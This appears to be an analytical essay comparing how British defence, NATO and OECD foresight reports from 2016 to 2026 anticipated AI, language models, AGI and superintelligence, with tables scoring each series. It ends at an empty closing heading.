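The 2018 edition was the first to include what the ministry calls "future worlds", after readers complained that a study based on trends made the future look too smooth. The team built these worlds with the grid method that GO-Science describes. One axis runs from powerful states to power spread among companies, cities and other groups, and the other runs from cooperation to competition. The four worlds are "multilateralism", "multipolarity", "network of actors" and "fragmentation".

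Neither axis concerns technology, and the main descriptions of the four worlds do not mention AI by name. AI appears in the economy chapter's version, where AI and automation create difficulties for many governments in the multilateral world and are easier to manage within the rival blocs of the multipolar one. The Ministry of Defence varied how fast innovation moves in general and how well governments control it, but did not include a world in which AI becomes far more capable than expected or one in which it stalls.

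The 2024 edition has five scenarios, which the Ministry of Defence calls "fictitious but plausible" pathways to a different world order. Their titles are:

- "Existential threats drive a new multilateral accommodation"
- "The current system endures in a multipolar world"
- "Changing spheres of influence"
- "Competition and decoupling leads to conflict and a deglobalised world"
- "Incremental instability leads to a new networked order"

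All five titles describe relations between states and other powers, and none names a technology. The team explains that shifts in the balance of power and the international system shape the pathways. This is a natural choice for a defence ministry, and the American scenarios had the same bias. The bias mattered more in 2024, because by then a technology had visibly changed what governments were arguing about.

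### ChatGPT as a tool for media and translation

The Futures Team used large language models in its research for the 2024 report, in a trial that the Ministry of Defence approved, and checked all the results. It also used AI to review the literature. The method otherwise resembled that of 2018. The team drew on more than 60 research papers and consulted over 10,000 people.

AI dropped from a focus area of its own in the 2018 edition to half of one of 22 trends in the 2024 edition, "Societies and economies will become increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent". The team also lists "big questions" about the future. Those on technology cover whether computer chips will keep improving at their old pace, how far the physical and virtual worlds will merge, and how people will adapt, but not how capable AI might become.

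The main section on AI runs to about four pages and begins with "edge" AI, meaning small systems that run on a phone, a car or a piece of clothing instead of in a distant data centre. The ministry cited an estimate that the number of such devices could triple by 2030. That may well happen, but the best-known advances of the previous four years had come from ever larger models that needed whole buildings full of chips. The section does not discuss the size of models or the computing power used to train them. A few pages earlier, the team suggests that "neuromorphic" chips, which imitate the brain's structure, could bring revolutionary advances in AI by 2055, although scaling was already producing such advances on existing types of chip.

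Generative AI then appears mainly as a way to make and alter media. The examples are digital copies of dead actors, better film dubbing, livelier museums and help for people with impaired speech. A separate box describes plans to cast James Dean, who died in 1955, in a new film. The ministry expected later uses in marketing, health care and education.

The 2024 edition mentions ChatGPT and Google's rival chatbot, Bard, in one sentence, as examples of software that processes language. The ministry expected such tools to help people find data, write reports, do business and read material in other languages. It said that by 2055 they "may be helping to break down language barriers". ChatGPT could already translate between major languages when it was released, so this forecast was of little use to planners.

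The section's clearest dated forecast is that AI is likely to surpass people on "image-based tasks" by 2030. This is a strange forecast to draw from its source, a *Neuroscience News* article of July 2023 titled "AI vs Human Reasoning: GPT-3 Matches College Undergraduates". The headline describes a reasoning result that had already been achieved, and GPT-3 was a three-year-old model that worked with text, not images. The ministry could have concluded that language models were starting to match educated people on some reasoning tests, but instead it made a forecast about images for seven years after the article. The 2018 edition had already said that AI was better than people at identifying faces.

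### Self-coding AI and video games

The Ministry of Defence came closest to anticipating the most important later development when it discussed AI that can "self-code or self-develop". It placed this "in the longer term" and called it "not an implausible development". It first suggested a use in computer games, where such a system might produce a personalised experience for each player. It also mentioned holidays in virtual space.

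Programming was already one of the main uses of language models when the team was writing. GitHub had been selling a coding assistant since 2022, and ChatGPT could write and correct short programs from its release. In October 2026, two years after the ministry published its forecast, Anthropic said in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae.

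A model that writes code under an engineer's direction is not improving itself unaided, and Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work. The ministry's phrase covers both activities, however, and writing code under direction was routine in the industry before the second edition of "longer term" forecasts could have gone to print. The choice of games as an example is a more serious flaw than the date. If AI writes the software that a company uses to build better AI, progress may speed up, and this is one route to the singularity that the ministry had listed in 2018. That possibility matters far more to a defence planner than games do.

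The same paragraph suggests that AI connected to the brain might one day interpret people's thoughts before they are conscious of them. The team was much more willing to speculate far ahead about what AI might learn about a person than about what AI might be able to do.

### How old the evidence was

The references in the 2024 edition give an estimate of its production lag. The latest one in the technology chapter dates from April 2024, five months before publication. The latest in the AI section is a news item about AI and elections from 12 October 2023, which gives a lag of about eleven months. Two details in the text fit that estimate. The executive summary describes the world "five years" after the 2018 edition, although six had passed by publication. The passage on chatbots uses the name Bard, which Google changed to Gemini in February 2024, so the team had probably finished the passage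 before then and did not return to it.

Eleven months is not unusual for a document of more than 400 pages, and the Ministry of Defence could not have included models that came out in the summer of 2024. But most of its sources were much older than the latest one. The AI section has 22 footnotes before it turns to digital twins, which are computer models of physical objects. Eighteen cite only work from before ChatGPT's release, some from as early as 2017. The source on self-coding AI and games is from 2020. The team seems to have added a few paragraphs about generative AI to a section it had largely researched before 2023.

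The section does not mention GPT-4, which was seven months old at the date of the latest AI footnote, so lag explains less than it first appears to. More likely, the team updated its examples without reconsidering its view of AI.

The corresponding gap was longer in the 2018 edition. The newest source in the Ministry of Defence's main AI passage is from July 2017, 15 months before publication, although the pages on military AI use material from January 2018. The lag did little harm, because no language model of the time would have impressed a general reader.

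### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

Neither edition discusses AGI in its main passage on AI. The 2024 edition also does not mention the term in its executive summary, its chapter on drivers of change or its list of acronyms, though the list is weak evidence because it omits AI too. The 2024 summary, drivers chapter and AI section do not mention superintelligence or the loss of human control either.

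The Ministry of Defence came nearest to the subject in a closing essay on how states might rebuild trust. It sensibly warned that an unrestricted, competitive approach to developing AI "could generate new risks with far-reaching global consequences", and suggested that rival powers might cooperate on safety. The essay treats AI as a matter for diplomacy, alongside traffic control in space, but does not identify the risks. They might be accidents with autonomous weapons, a flood of disinformation or machines that people cannot control, and each would need a different government policy.

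The ministry had said more about this in 2018, when it mentioned a singularity, a rogue AI and the possibility of conscious machines. Its discussion was brief and sometimes careless, but readers could learn from it that serious people worried about such things. By 2024 this worry was much more central to British policy. The government had hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and civilian officials had published scenarios devoted to AI in 2030. The main AI section of the defence ministry's 2024 report mentions neither the summit nor the scenarios.

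The omission mattered because the document was meant to inform the Strategic Defence Review, which the new Labour government had just announced. On its official page for the new edition, the Ministry of Defence described *Global Strategic Trends* as "an important body of evidence" for the review. Officials who relied on it would have had good material on climate, population and great-power rivalry, but no view on whether AI might match human beings within the lifetime of a new warship.

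### The five questions

| Question | 2018 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Were language models or generative AI named? | No, nor any software that writes | Yes, with ChatGPT and Bard as examples |
| Was one system expected to do many tasks? | No. Faces, Go and poker are separate achievements | Partly. It lists many uses but does not discuss breadth |
| Is there a date or rate? | Autonomous intelligence by 2050, and figures for funding | Image-based tasks by 2030. Most other changes are undated or due by 2055 |
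| Did the authors foresee the consequences? | Several, though mostly from robots and automation | Several, but most had already begun |
| How did they treat AGI? | An unexplained "singularity" and a fear of rogue AI | "Self-developing" AI, with no discussion of AGI in the AI section |

The 2018 edition does best on the fourth question. The Ministry of Defence warned that the shift to a more automated economy would probably happen faster than the industrial revolution, leaving less time to adjust. It also saw that AI might raise productivity without creating jobs. It was less successful at identifying who would be affected. It estimated that more than half of jobs were at risk in many countries in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and between 20 and 40 per cent in developed countries, and it thought China might be hit hardest because of its factories. It expected employers to value emotional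 intelligence, creativity, persuasion and innovation. Language models can write a story or argue a case, so at least two of those skills offered less protection than the ministry supposed. The American edition of 2017 was a better guide because it warned about white-collar services.

On disinformation, the team foresaw that states would use algorithms to study people's social media and work out how to manipulate them. In this account, people still wrote the messages. The team did not foresee that machines could write them too, which was a larger change and cost less.

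The 2018 report's most perceptive remark, in a passage on law, is about how people would respond to machines. The ministry wrote that conscious machines would raise hard moral questions, but that "perhaps more plausibly" people would come to believe that some machines were conscious, and some people would form strong emotional attachments to them. It had in mind robots with appealing features, especially those that care for people. The chatbots that people now treat as friends have no bodies, but anyone who had taken the passage seriously in 2018 would have been better prepared for them.

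In 2024 the Ministry of Defence identified the right consequences more directly: fewer jobs for people as productivity rises, fake sexual images, and false information meant to influence elections. It also predicted more work on detecting deepfakes. These predictions deserve less credit as foresight because the ministry's own sources were already reporting most of them as current events. The forecast about work is a single sentence that gives no occupations, numbers or dates, even though the report lists "report writing", which was part of the team's own work, among the uses of ChatGPT.

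## NATO and US defence technology forecasts

NATO's research body, the Science & Technology Organization, publishes technology forecasts. The last three editions, from March 2020, March 2023 and April 2025, each look twenty years ahead. Two of them give ratings and dates for individual technologies, which makes the forecasts easier to check than Britain's *Global Strategic Trends*. In October 2019 NATO's defence ministers approved a list of seven "emerging and disruptive technologies", including AI, autonomy, data and hypersonic weapons. The 2020 and 2023 editions assess that list and later additions to it, drawing on a network of 5,000 to 6,000 scientists, engineers and analysts. The forecasts are advice to NATO's leaders and not the alliance's official position.

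### How NATO rates a technology

*Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020) divided each technology into a few "focus areas" and gave each area four ratings. One is maturity, measured on a nine-step scale of "technology readiness levels" that NASA developed. At level 1 researchers have observed the basic principles, at level 4 a component works in the laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in a realistic setting, and at level 9 the finished system has worked on real missions. Another rating, the "horizon", is the year in which the technology should be fully mature.

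Impact depends on how much a technology improves a quality such as speed, accuracy or cost. An improvement of 10 to 50 per cent is "moderate", 50 to 100 per cent is "high", and anything above that is "revolutionary". A technology is also "revolutionary" if it does something people had thought impractical or impossible. Reding and Eaton admitted that this was "somewhat subjective and imprecise". The last rating, attention, is a technology's position on a cycle of public excitement and disappointment popularised by the consultancy Gartner, and is based partly on web searches.

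These scales suit a missile better than a language model. A missile has one purpose, and engineers can test whether its engine works in a wind tunnel. A chatbot might be at level 9 for drafting a letter but level 4 for planning an operation. The top band for impact also has no upper limit, so a technology that triples performance gets the same rating as one that multiplies it by a hundred. In 2020, data, AI and autonomy each received two "revolutionary" ratings, and the scores did not distinguish AI from the other two.

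### AI's ratings before ChatGPT

*Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, 2023) updated the ratings three years later. Neither edition separately rates natural language processing (software that handles human language), generative AI or AGI.

| Focus area | 2020 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| "Advanced algorithms" (2020), "advanced AI" (2023) | Revolutionary, level 4, mature by 2030 | Revolutionary, level 3–4, mature in 2035 or later |
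| Applications of AI | Revolutionary, level 6, mature by 2030 | High, level 5–6, mature in 2025–2030 |
| Close teamwork between people and AI | High, level 4, mature by 2035 | Revolutionary, level 3–4, mature in 2035 or later |
| Defeating an enemy's AI | No separate rating | Revolutionary, level 3–4, mature in 2030–2035 |

Between 2020 and 2023, the forecast date for the most advanced AI moved at least five years later, although OpenAI had described GPT-3 in the meantime. The new label may explain part of the change, since the 2023 text on "advanced AI" includes progress towards general AI, a more distant goal than better algorithms. The method also changed. The 2020 ratings came mostly from NATO's own technology monitoring and existing forecasts, while the 2023 ratings relied heavily on a survey of the research network.

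That survey ran from early September to the beginning of November 2022, closing a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. Roughly 400 of some 5,000 people replied (about 8 per cent), and each rated only the technologies they knew. The experts cannot be blamed for missing ChatGPT, but nothing in their answers suggests that two and a half years of GPT-3 had made them expect advanced AI sooner.

Reding and colleagues also based their impact ratings partly on the previous edition's results, which made it harder for a new development to change them. They dropped the attention rating because they thought it added little to the maturity scale. Of the four ratings, only attention could have registered a sudden surge of public interest, such as the one ChatGPT caused four months before they published.

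### Language software in 2020 and 2023

Reding and Eaton drew on "technology watch cards", short notes by NATO researchers on promising developments. The cards were current to February 2019, the month OpenAI announced GPT-2. Their edition appeared in March 2020, shortly after the scaling-law paper and shortly before GPT-3.

The forecasts presented language technology mainly as a convenience. Intelligence staff would have assistants like Siri or Alexa, search engines would infer what a user meant, and soldiers would carry an instant translator. "Chat-bot" is one of the keywords for AI, but the appendix on AI does not discuss chatbots or mention GPT-2.

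Reding and Eaton saw "early indications that AI research is reaching a plateau" and repeated other writers' warnings of an AI winter, a period of slow growth and disappointment. The promising ways forward they listed included chips that imitate the brain, quantum computing and methods that learn from smaller data sets. Two months later OpenAI made substantial progress with GPT-3, a much bigger network of a familiar kind, trained on far more data.

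NATO's *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* defined AGI as human-level generalised intelligent behaviour, called it a very difficult "or perhaps even chimeric goal", and judged it unlikely within twenty years. The forecast was unusually clear, and readers could plan around it, whereas the US National Intelligence Council wrote a year later only that the timing was unclear. The forecast runs to 2040, so it is too early to call it wrong. It looked cautious in 2020, but after the progress of 2026 it looks like a risky basis for planning.

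By 2023, Reding and colleagues knew more about AI's progress with language. They wrote that software had reached human-level performance in understanding it, and they expected human-like conversation between people and machines. They called generative AI one of the most challenging areas of the field. Yet their appendix on AI does not name GPT-3, ChatGPT or large language models. It mentions the transformer only as a single word in a list of techniques, under the heading of recurrent neural networks, the older design that transformers had largely replaced.

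Production lag is only a partial excuse. According to the credits, many of the illustrations came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator released in December 2022. The team was therefore still preparing the document after ChatGPT came out, and was using generative AI to illustrate it.

The team had also built a tool called STEAM, which uses AI to look for patterns in millions of research papers. Its picture of the most common keywords in AI research includes "image", "convolutional" (a type of network used mostly for pictures), "robot" and "covid", but not "language", "text" or "transformer". Reding and colleagues described STEAM's results as "more indicative than definitive", but the picture shows how any scan that counts papers can miss an important advance. A few laboratories were making the most important one with a handful of very large models while thousands of researchers were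 still publishing about images.

The 2023 edition also suggested that another AI winter might arrive in five to ten years. That could still happen, since the period begins in 2028. But an official who followed the warning in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, would have prepared for a slowdown when the more immediate problem was rapid progress.

### The 2025 edition

The NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* rates six broad trends instead of individual technologies. One is the "race for AI and quantum superiority", so AI, which is in mass use, shares a single score and timeline with quantum technology, which the organization says few people have put to practical use. More detailed ratings may exist elsewhere, since Wilton Park's *Science and technology trends* calls the published document the "public release version".

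The forecast now covers generative AI, which the NATO Science & Technology Organization expected to transform scientific research, mainly through better data analysis. The same chapter has one sentence on AGI, predicting that its effects will be "even more revolutionary" if anyone develops it. The chapter omits the 2020 prediction that AGI was unlikely within twenty years and gives no new estimate. It does give dates for quantum computing, citing experts who expect reliable machines by 2029 and an industry worth trillions of dollars by 2035. The American threat assessment of 2026 also covered future quantum computers but did not cover AGI, although Congress had by then demanded that the Pentagon plan for it.

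Most of the AI material concerns competition between the United States and China, measured by research spending, highly cited papers and trained staff. These figures help ministers judge which country is ahead, but are of little use for forecasting what AI will be able to do in 2030. According to the executive summary, synthetic biology will drive "the next revolutionary technology cycle". This was an odd judgment to publish in April 2025, when the AI cycle was plainly still speeding up.

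After ChatGPT's release, NATO revised its 2021 AI strategy, and the new version dealt with adopting generative AI as well as with its capabilities. NATO cited the "widespread availability" of tools that generate complex text, computer code, images and audio, and called it vital to use them as soon as possible. It treated writing and programming as work that it might itself automate.

### Whether a military purpose drew attention away from text

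Military planners look for military uses of technology, which could explain why they expected robots rather than chatbots. The plainest example is *Joint Operating Environment 2035*, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff published in July 2016. It organises the future around six kinds of conflict, including ideological violence and a contest for cyberspace. It forecasts that advances in autonomy and machine learning will produce robots that operate in swarms, make decisions, use lethal force, gather intelligence and shorten response times. The transformer did not yet exist, so the Joint Chiefs could hardly have described a large language model, but they could have considered how machine learning might affect headquarters staff who write reports.

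The NATO series shows some of the same bias. Reding and Eaton expected autonomous systems to mature by 2025, five years before AI algorithms, and looked forward to a time when "every soldier acts as a company". NATO Allied Command Transformation, the command that prepares the alliance's forces for the future, presented the 2023 findings as part of a move towards "autonomous, networked, and precise" capabilities. An outside critique, *A Critical View Of NATO’s Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, argues that the alliance's mission naturally leads it to focus on defence uses of AI. It adds that NATO treats innovation as an external force acting on politics, even though culture and institutions also shape technology.

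But this explanation doesn't hold, because Reding and Eaton did consider office work. They sorted AI's military uses into ten groups, and only two of them, weapons and unmanned vehicles, are mainly about machines on the battlefield. The others include medicine, training, logistics, long-term planning and the management of money and programmes. For office work, they imagined software that analyses costs, predicts breakdowns and recommends decisions, rather than generative AI.

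A military outlook may have made these forecasts more likely to miss language models, but it cannot have been the main cause. *Global Trends 2040* covers economics and society at length and does not focus on robots, but it missed language models too. The keywords that STEAM found came from research papers, most of them with no military purpose, and text was missing from those as well.

NATO's reports examine each technology first for the alliance's own forces and then for an enemy's, and considering enemy use helped NATO anticipate fake media early. In March 2020 Reding and Eaton warned that fabricated speech and video, combined with automated social media accounts, would greatly increase the scale of attacks on public opinion. One of their "conjecture cards", short imagined uses of a technology meant to provoke discussion, describes AI that creates false media reports and social media posts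 as events unfold, or communicates in real time with chosen people. Such reports and posts are mostly text, whereas a year later the National Intelligence Council was still thinking mainly about video.

The card gives no date or probability, and it describes a weapon rather than a general writing tool. Still, an officer who took it seriously would have been better prepared for 2023 than most readers of foresight reports. By 2025 the NATO Science & Technology Organization could cite studies showing that large language models write highly persuasive propaganda with little human editing. It also considered it "nearly certain" that live chatbots would prove able to influence people's behaviour, but noted that nobody had a way to measure that influence.

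### The five questions

The table covers the passages on AI in each edition.

| Question | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the authors name language models or generative AI? | No, but one card imagines machine-written reports and posts | Generative AI and synthetic text, but not large language models | Yes, both |
| Did they expect one system to do many tasks? | No. They list separate uses | Only in a card on general AI | Partly. AI changes many industries, but the breadth of a single model gets no discussion |
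| Did they give a date or a rate? | 2030 for algorithms and applications | 2025–2030 for applications, 2035 or later for advanced AI | Only a shared timeline for AI and quantum |
| Did they foresee the consequences? | Fake media and faster science | The same, in more detail | Mostly consequences that had already begun |
| How did they treat AGI? | Unlikely within twenty years | A card in which AI surpasses humanity | One conditional sentence |

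The 2023 card on general AI describes a future in which "AI surpassing the capabilities of humanity" has arrived, which is closer to superintelligence than to the human-level machine of 2020. It gives no date either. But it gave planners a reason to discuss a possibility that the same series had described three years earlier as probably beyond their horizon.

On the fourth question, the series is strongest on science. Reding and Eaton called faster research a "fundamental" disruption and predicted that people and AI reasoning together would be a powerful way to explore new fields. By 2026 AI was settling famous problems in mathematics, and this forecast had held up better than anything in the British or American reports on the same subject. They said much less about civilian jobs, which were outside their remit.

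The 2020 and 2023 editions also came close to identifying the consequence that matters most for the speed of progress, that AI could speed up its own development. Both end a list of advances in computing, such as database design and cloud services, with "using AI to bootstrap the development of AI". Neither appendix on AI explains how that might work or how it would affect the dates in the ratings. If it happens, a horizon of 2035 could be many years too late.

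## The OECD's foresight work on AI

The OECD advises governments, mostly of wealthy democracies, on economic and social policy. Although it has no armed forces to plan for, its forecasters also pictured AI largely as robots in 2016. Ten years later, OECD staff published scenarios devoted entirely to AI. They treated both AGI and superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human performance in nearly every cognitive field) as plausible by 2030. This was a bigger change in outlook than in either the British or the NATO series.

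### One technology among ten

*Future technology trends* (2016), a chapter of the OECD's Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook, covers ten technologies, including AI, blockchain, very small satellites and 3D printing. The OECD chose them from six recent foresight exercises, done by or for Canada, Finland, Germany, Britain, Russia and the European Commission. It was therefore likely to miss anything that all six had missed.

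The chapter looks 10 to 15 years ahead, to between 2026 and 2031, so readers can begin to check its forecasts. The OECD expected the "cognitive power of machines" to surpass that of humans, but gave no date. It also wrote that creative work, tacit knowledge and social skills would probably remain in human hands "over the next few decades". Both statements can be true only if machines overtake people much later, or only at some kinds of thinking, and the OECD did not say which it meant. It was far more exact about connected devices, and expected the number in and around homes in member countries to rise from 1 billion to 14 billion by 2022.

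The OECD did better on jobs. It argued that automation would depend on whether a task was routine, in both manual and intellectual work, and that people in administrative and analytical jobs might come under particular pressure. Two years later, the British defence ministry was still mainly worried about factories. But the OECD was wrong to divide tasks by whether they were routine, since a language model can draft a wedding speech as easily as a standard letter.

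### A definition with no room for writing

The OECD's book *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) covers AI "in the present and near term", according to its introduction. The opening chapter, *The technical landscape*, sets AGI aside as a possible longer-term development. A short box, reused from a 2017 publication, describes AGI as a machine that could learn by reading, invent things and react to the unexpected. It puts AGI's possible arrival "perhaps sometime during the 21st century".

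The chapter's main example of progress is AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016. To show how AI systems work, the OECD described a credit scorer, an aid for people with impaired sight, a later version of AlphaGo and a driverless car, none of which writes text. It did list natural language processing among the fields making significant progress, but noted that such software often combined statistics with hand-written grammar rules, a kind of combination it called promising. The expert group whose discussions fed into the book met until February 2019, the month OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had learned from text alone.

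The same expert group had helped write a definition of AI that was meant to be technology-neutral and lasting. It described a system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" affecting its surroundings, a list that does not obviously include generated writing such as a poem. By 2024 the OECD had added "content" to the list, an output the earlier experts had not been thinking about.

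### Superintelligence without language models

Two years after the book, the OECD's foresight staff took a much bolder view in *Global Scenarios 2035* (Cass-Beggs, Markle and colleagues, 2021), which describes three possible worlds. "Multitrack World" has split into separate digital and economic blocs. In "Virtual Worlds" people spend most of their lives in virtual reality. In "Vulnerable World" technology has advanced faster than expected and humanity faces several threats to its survival.

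AI helps to drive the last of these. Countries compete for supremacy in AI, which brings general AI closer but prevents them from agreeing on enforceable standards for alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals match what people want. Other drivers contribute too. The innovation boom begins with Covid-19 and climate change, and engineered pandemics or colliding satellites would leave the world vulnerable even if AI had not advanced. In "Multitrack World", an arms race creates a high risk that somebody will develop AGI without sufficient safeguards.

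In a separate box on "unaligned artificial intelligence", Cass-Beggs and colleagues made the argument without fiction. They wrote that humanity "could lose control of its future trajectory" if machines' capacity for unsupervised learning and self-improvement surpassed that of the human brain, and that no existing safeguard could guarantee that a superintelligent system would share human values. They suggested discussing whether the OECD should create a body for existential risks. The US National Intelligence Council's coverage of the subject that year was limited to the words "runaway AI".

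GPT-3 was already public, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues did not mention language models. Their closest reference was to real-time translation in virtual reality. They correctly placed "massive breakthroughs" in AI in the early 2020s, but in their story these lead to smart glasses and then to the metaverse. Officials who read the scenarios carefully would have been prepared to discuss the control of superintelligence but not the arrival of chatbots.

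### After ChatGPT

The OECD published separate papers on language models and generative AI in 2023, and drew on both in *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of its Digital Economy Outlook. The chapter uses the first paper's definition of language models, which covers large and small systems built with anything from hand-written rules to deep learning. This definition is accurate, but so broad that it includes both a 1990s translation program and GPT-4. The generative AI paper, by Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill, supplied a definition closer to what had changed, describing systems that create new content, usually in response to a prompt.

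The OECD admitted that generative AI "took many by surprise" in late 2022, although some researchers had expected it. Investors reacted quickly. By the OECD's figures, venture capital for generative AI rose from $1.3 billion in 2022 (1 per cent of all venture investment in AI) to $17.8 billion in 2023 (18 per cent).

The chapter explains well why one model can do many jobs. Developers train a "foundation model" on a huge amount of data, and others adapt it to particular uses. The OECD saw that this would make smaller firms dependent on the few companies able to pay for the training. It was more hesitant about where the trend led. It still classed most AI as narrow, called AGI "a controversial concept", and reported that many experts thought speculation about AGI distracted from nearer dangers. It presented loss of control as something that "some experts argue" and immediately added that others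 dispute it.

### Ten benefits, ten risks and ten priorities

The OECD also set up an Expert Group on AI Futures. According to PPC Land's *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape*, about seventy specialists contributed to the group's first major report. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* lists Francesca Rossi of IBM and Stuart Russell of Berkeley among those who chaired the group. Russell has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI.

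The group started with a survey about possible benefits, risks and solutions, and discussed the early results in September 2023. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) records that the meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, so participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. In its first year, the group identified and prioritised more than 100 benefits, risks and policy measures, according to a later OECD meeting summary (2025).

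The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) narrowed the potential benefits, risks and policy priorities to ten of each. The benefits include faster scientific progress, higher productivity and better forecasting. The risks named in the abstract include more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud that harm democracy, accidents in critical systems, and worse inequality and poverty. The policy priorities include clearer liability rules, AI "red lines" (limits that nobody should cross), better risk management and more investment in AI safety.

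The abstract also mentions concentration of power. The OECD had already described its cause, the cost of training, in the Digital Economy Outlook. The abstract does not mention AGI or loss of control. Safety investment and red lines are sensible responses to loss of control, but equally to fraud or faulty medical software, so an official reading the abstract would not learn that one of the group's chairs considered loss of control a serious danger.

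### Nine scales for measuring AI

In 2025 the OECD published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* presented them as a "principled and cautious framework" for tracking progress towards AGI, which would let governments check technology companies' claims. The indicators helped to fill the gap that the American chart of 2021 had left between narrow AI and AGI.

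There are nine scales, each running from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The OECD gave the best AI systems of late 2024 these scores:

| Score | Abilities |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking (checking one's own reasoning); physical manipulation; robotic intelligence |

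The low marks reflect how much each scale covers. Language includes tone, speech and the number of languages, and problem solving includes unfamiliar situations as well as exam questions. But each scale gives only a single whole number. A system that proves difficult theorems but is helpless in an unfamiliar kitchen gets one score for problem solving, and it could improve enormously at mathematics without that score changing.

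### Four trajectories to 2030

The OECD built its most detailed work on the future of AI around these indicators. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios. Docherty had also worked on the 2021 scenarios. The paper uses information available up to October 2025 and was published on 3 February 2026, a lag of about four months, compared with eleven for the British defence ministry's 2024 edition. It covers less than five years ahead, whereas the OECD's 2021 work covered 14.

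They reviewed the research literature, extended recent trends and interviewed nine experts, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Eight of the nine worked at universities and one at Britain's AI Security Institute, and none worked for an AI company. The Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the scenarios.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Scores for language, problem solving and robotic intelligence | Longest software task | Historical parallel |
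|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Much as in 2025, and needs a lot of human help | 3, 2, 2 | 4 hours | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined tasks | 4, 3, 2 | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | 4, 4, 3 | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
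| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | 5, 5, 4 | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

The task lengths are the time a human expert would need for a task that AI completes in at least half of its attempts. Hobbs and colleagues started from 137 minutes for software engineering, a figure that had been doubling every seven months. (Elsewhere they give 217 minutes, apparently a slip for 2 hours 17 minutes.) In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before. In Progress Continues, the pace stays the same, and in Progress Accelerates, each doubling comes 10 per cent faster.

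The results are more dramatic than they look, because the paper counts a day as 24 hours. Its month is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which would take a person working 40 hours a week 18 weeks. The "24 days" of Progress Continues are therefore more than three months of full-time work.

The fastest scenario also depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling of task length takes 10 per cent less time than the last, which Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". The intervals are then 7 months, 6.3, 5.67 and so on, and they add up to only 70 months even if the doublings never end. The formula therefore predicts tasks of unlimited length within six years, and no real trend could continue that way. Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at tasks one month long. They say the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30 per cent less time than the last, or in 2034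 if it took 3 per cent less.

### The evidence for each scenario

Hobbs and colleagues cited signs that larger models were bringing smaller gains as evidence that AI progress could stall. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for output from GPT-4.5, its largest model, as for output from GPT-4o, but users did not prefer GPT-4.5. However, GPT-4.5 scored much better on many tests, and Hobbs and colleagues thought it likely that five years of research would produce at least some improvement.

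The case for a slowdown rests more on reasoning. Since 2024, developers have trained models to work through problems step by step and rewarded them for correct answers. This works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and may not carry over to messier work. Cost is another obstacle, because each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times as much computing power as the last. However, the five American companies that spend the most expected to invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026, which suggests they expected further growth to be profitable.

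The Progress Continues scenario depends on that growth lasting. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that developers could keep scaling until 2030 and train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Training it might draw about 6 gigawatts of electricity, compared with the roughly 20 used by all data centres in the United States. Even then, AI might remain poor at learning from experience after its release, which Hobbs and colleagues regard as one of its main weaknesses.

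Acceleration depends mostly on AI helping to build better AI, a possibility that NATO's forecasters had mentioned in half a sentence. The evidence available in 2025 conflicted on whether AI speeds up programming. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26 per cent faster. In another trial, experienced developers were about 20 per cent slower with AI, though they believed they had been faster. Faster programming would not be enough if laboratories ran short of electricity or chips for their experiments.

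Each scenario has two variants with different mixes of abilities, such as "Forgetful AI", which reasons well but cannot retain what it learns. AGI and superintelligence are the variants of Progress Accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues define AGI as a score of 5 on all nine scales, including the two for physical skills. The more common definition covers only cognitive tasks, and their main scenario already meets it. Superintelligence scores above 5 on the seven non-physical scales, either because it does human tasks faster and more accurately or because it can do intellectual work that no person can.

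### No probabilities, but some expectations

Hobbs and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, and conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of them, including the two most extreme variants. This makes it hard for a finance ministry to plan, because a plateau in AI progress would call for a very different budget than AI that outperforms the ministry's entire staff.

When asked what they expected in 2030, the experts described abilities that fit the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, though they all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible and had little confidence in their dates. This finding appears near the end of the paper but not in the executive summary, where the four scenarios look equally likely. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses a similar format, with five scenarios for the same year.

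### The scenarios against AI in December 2026

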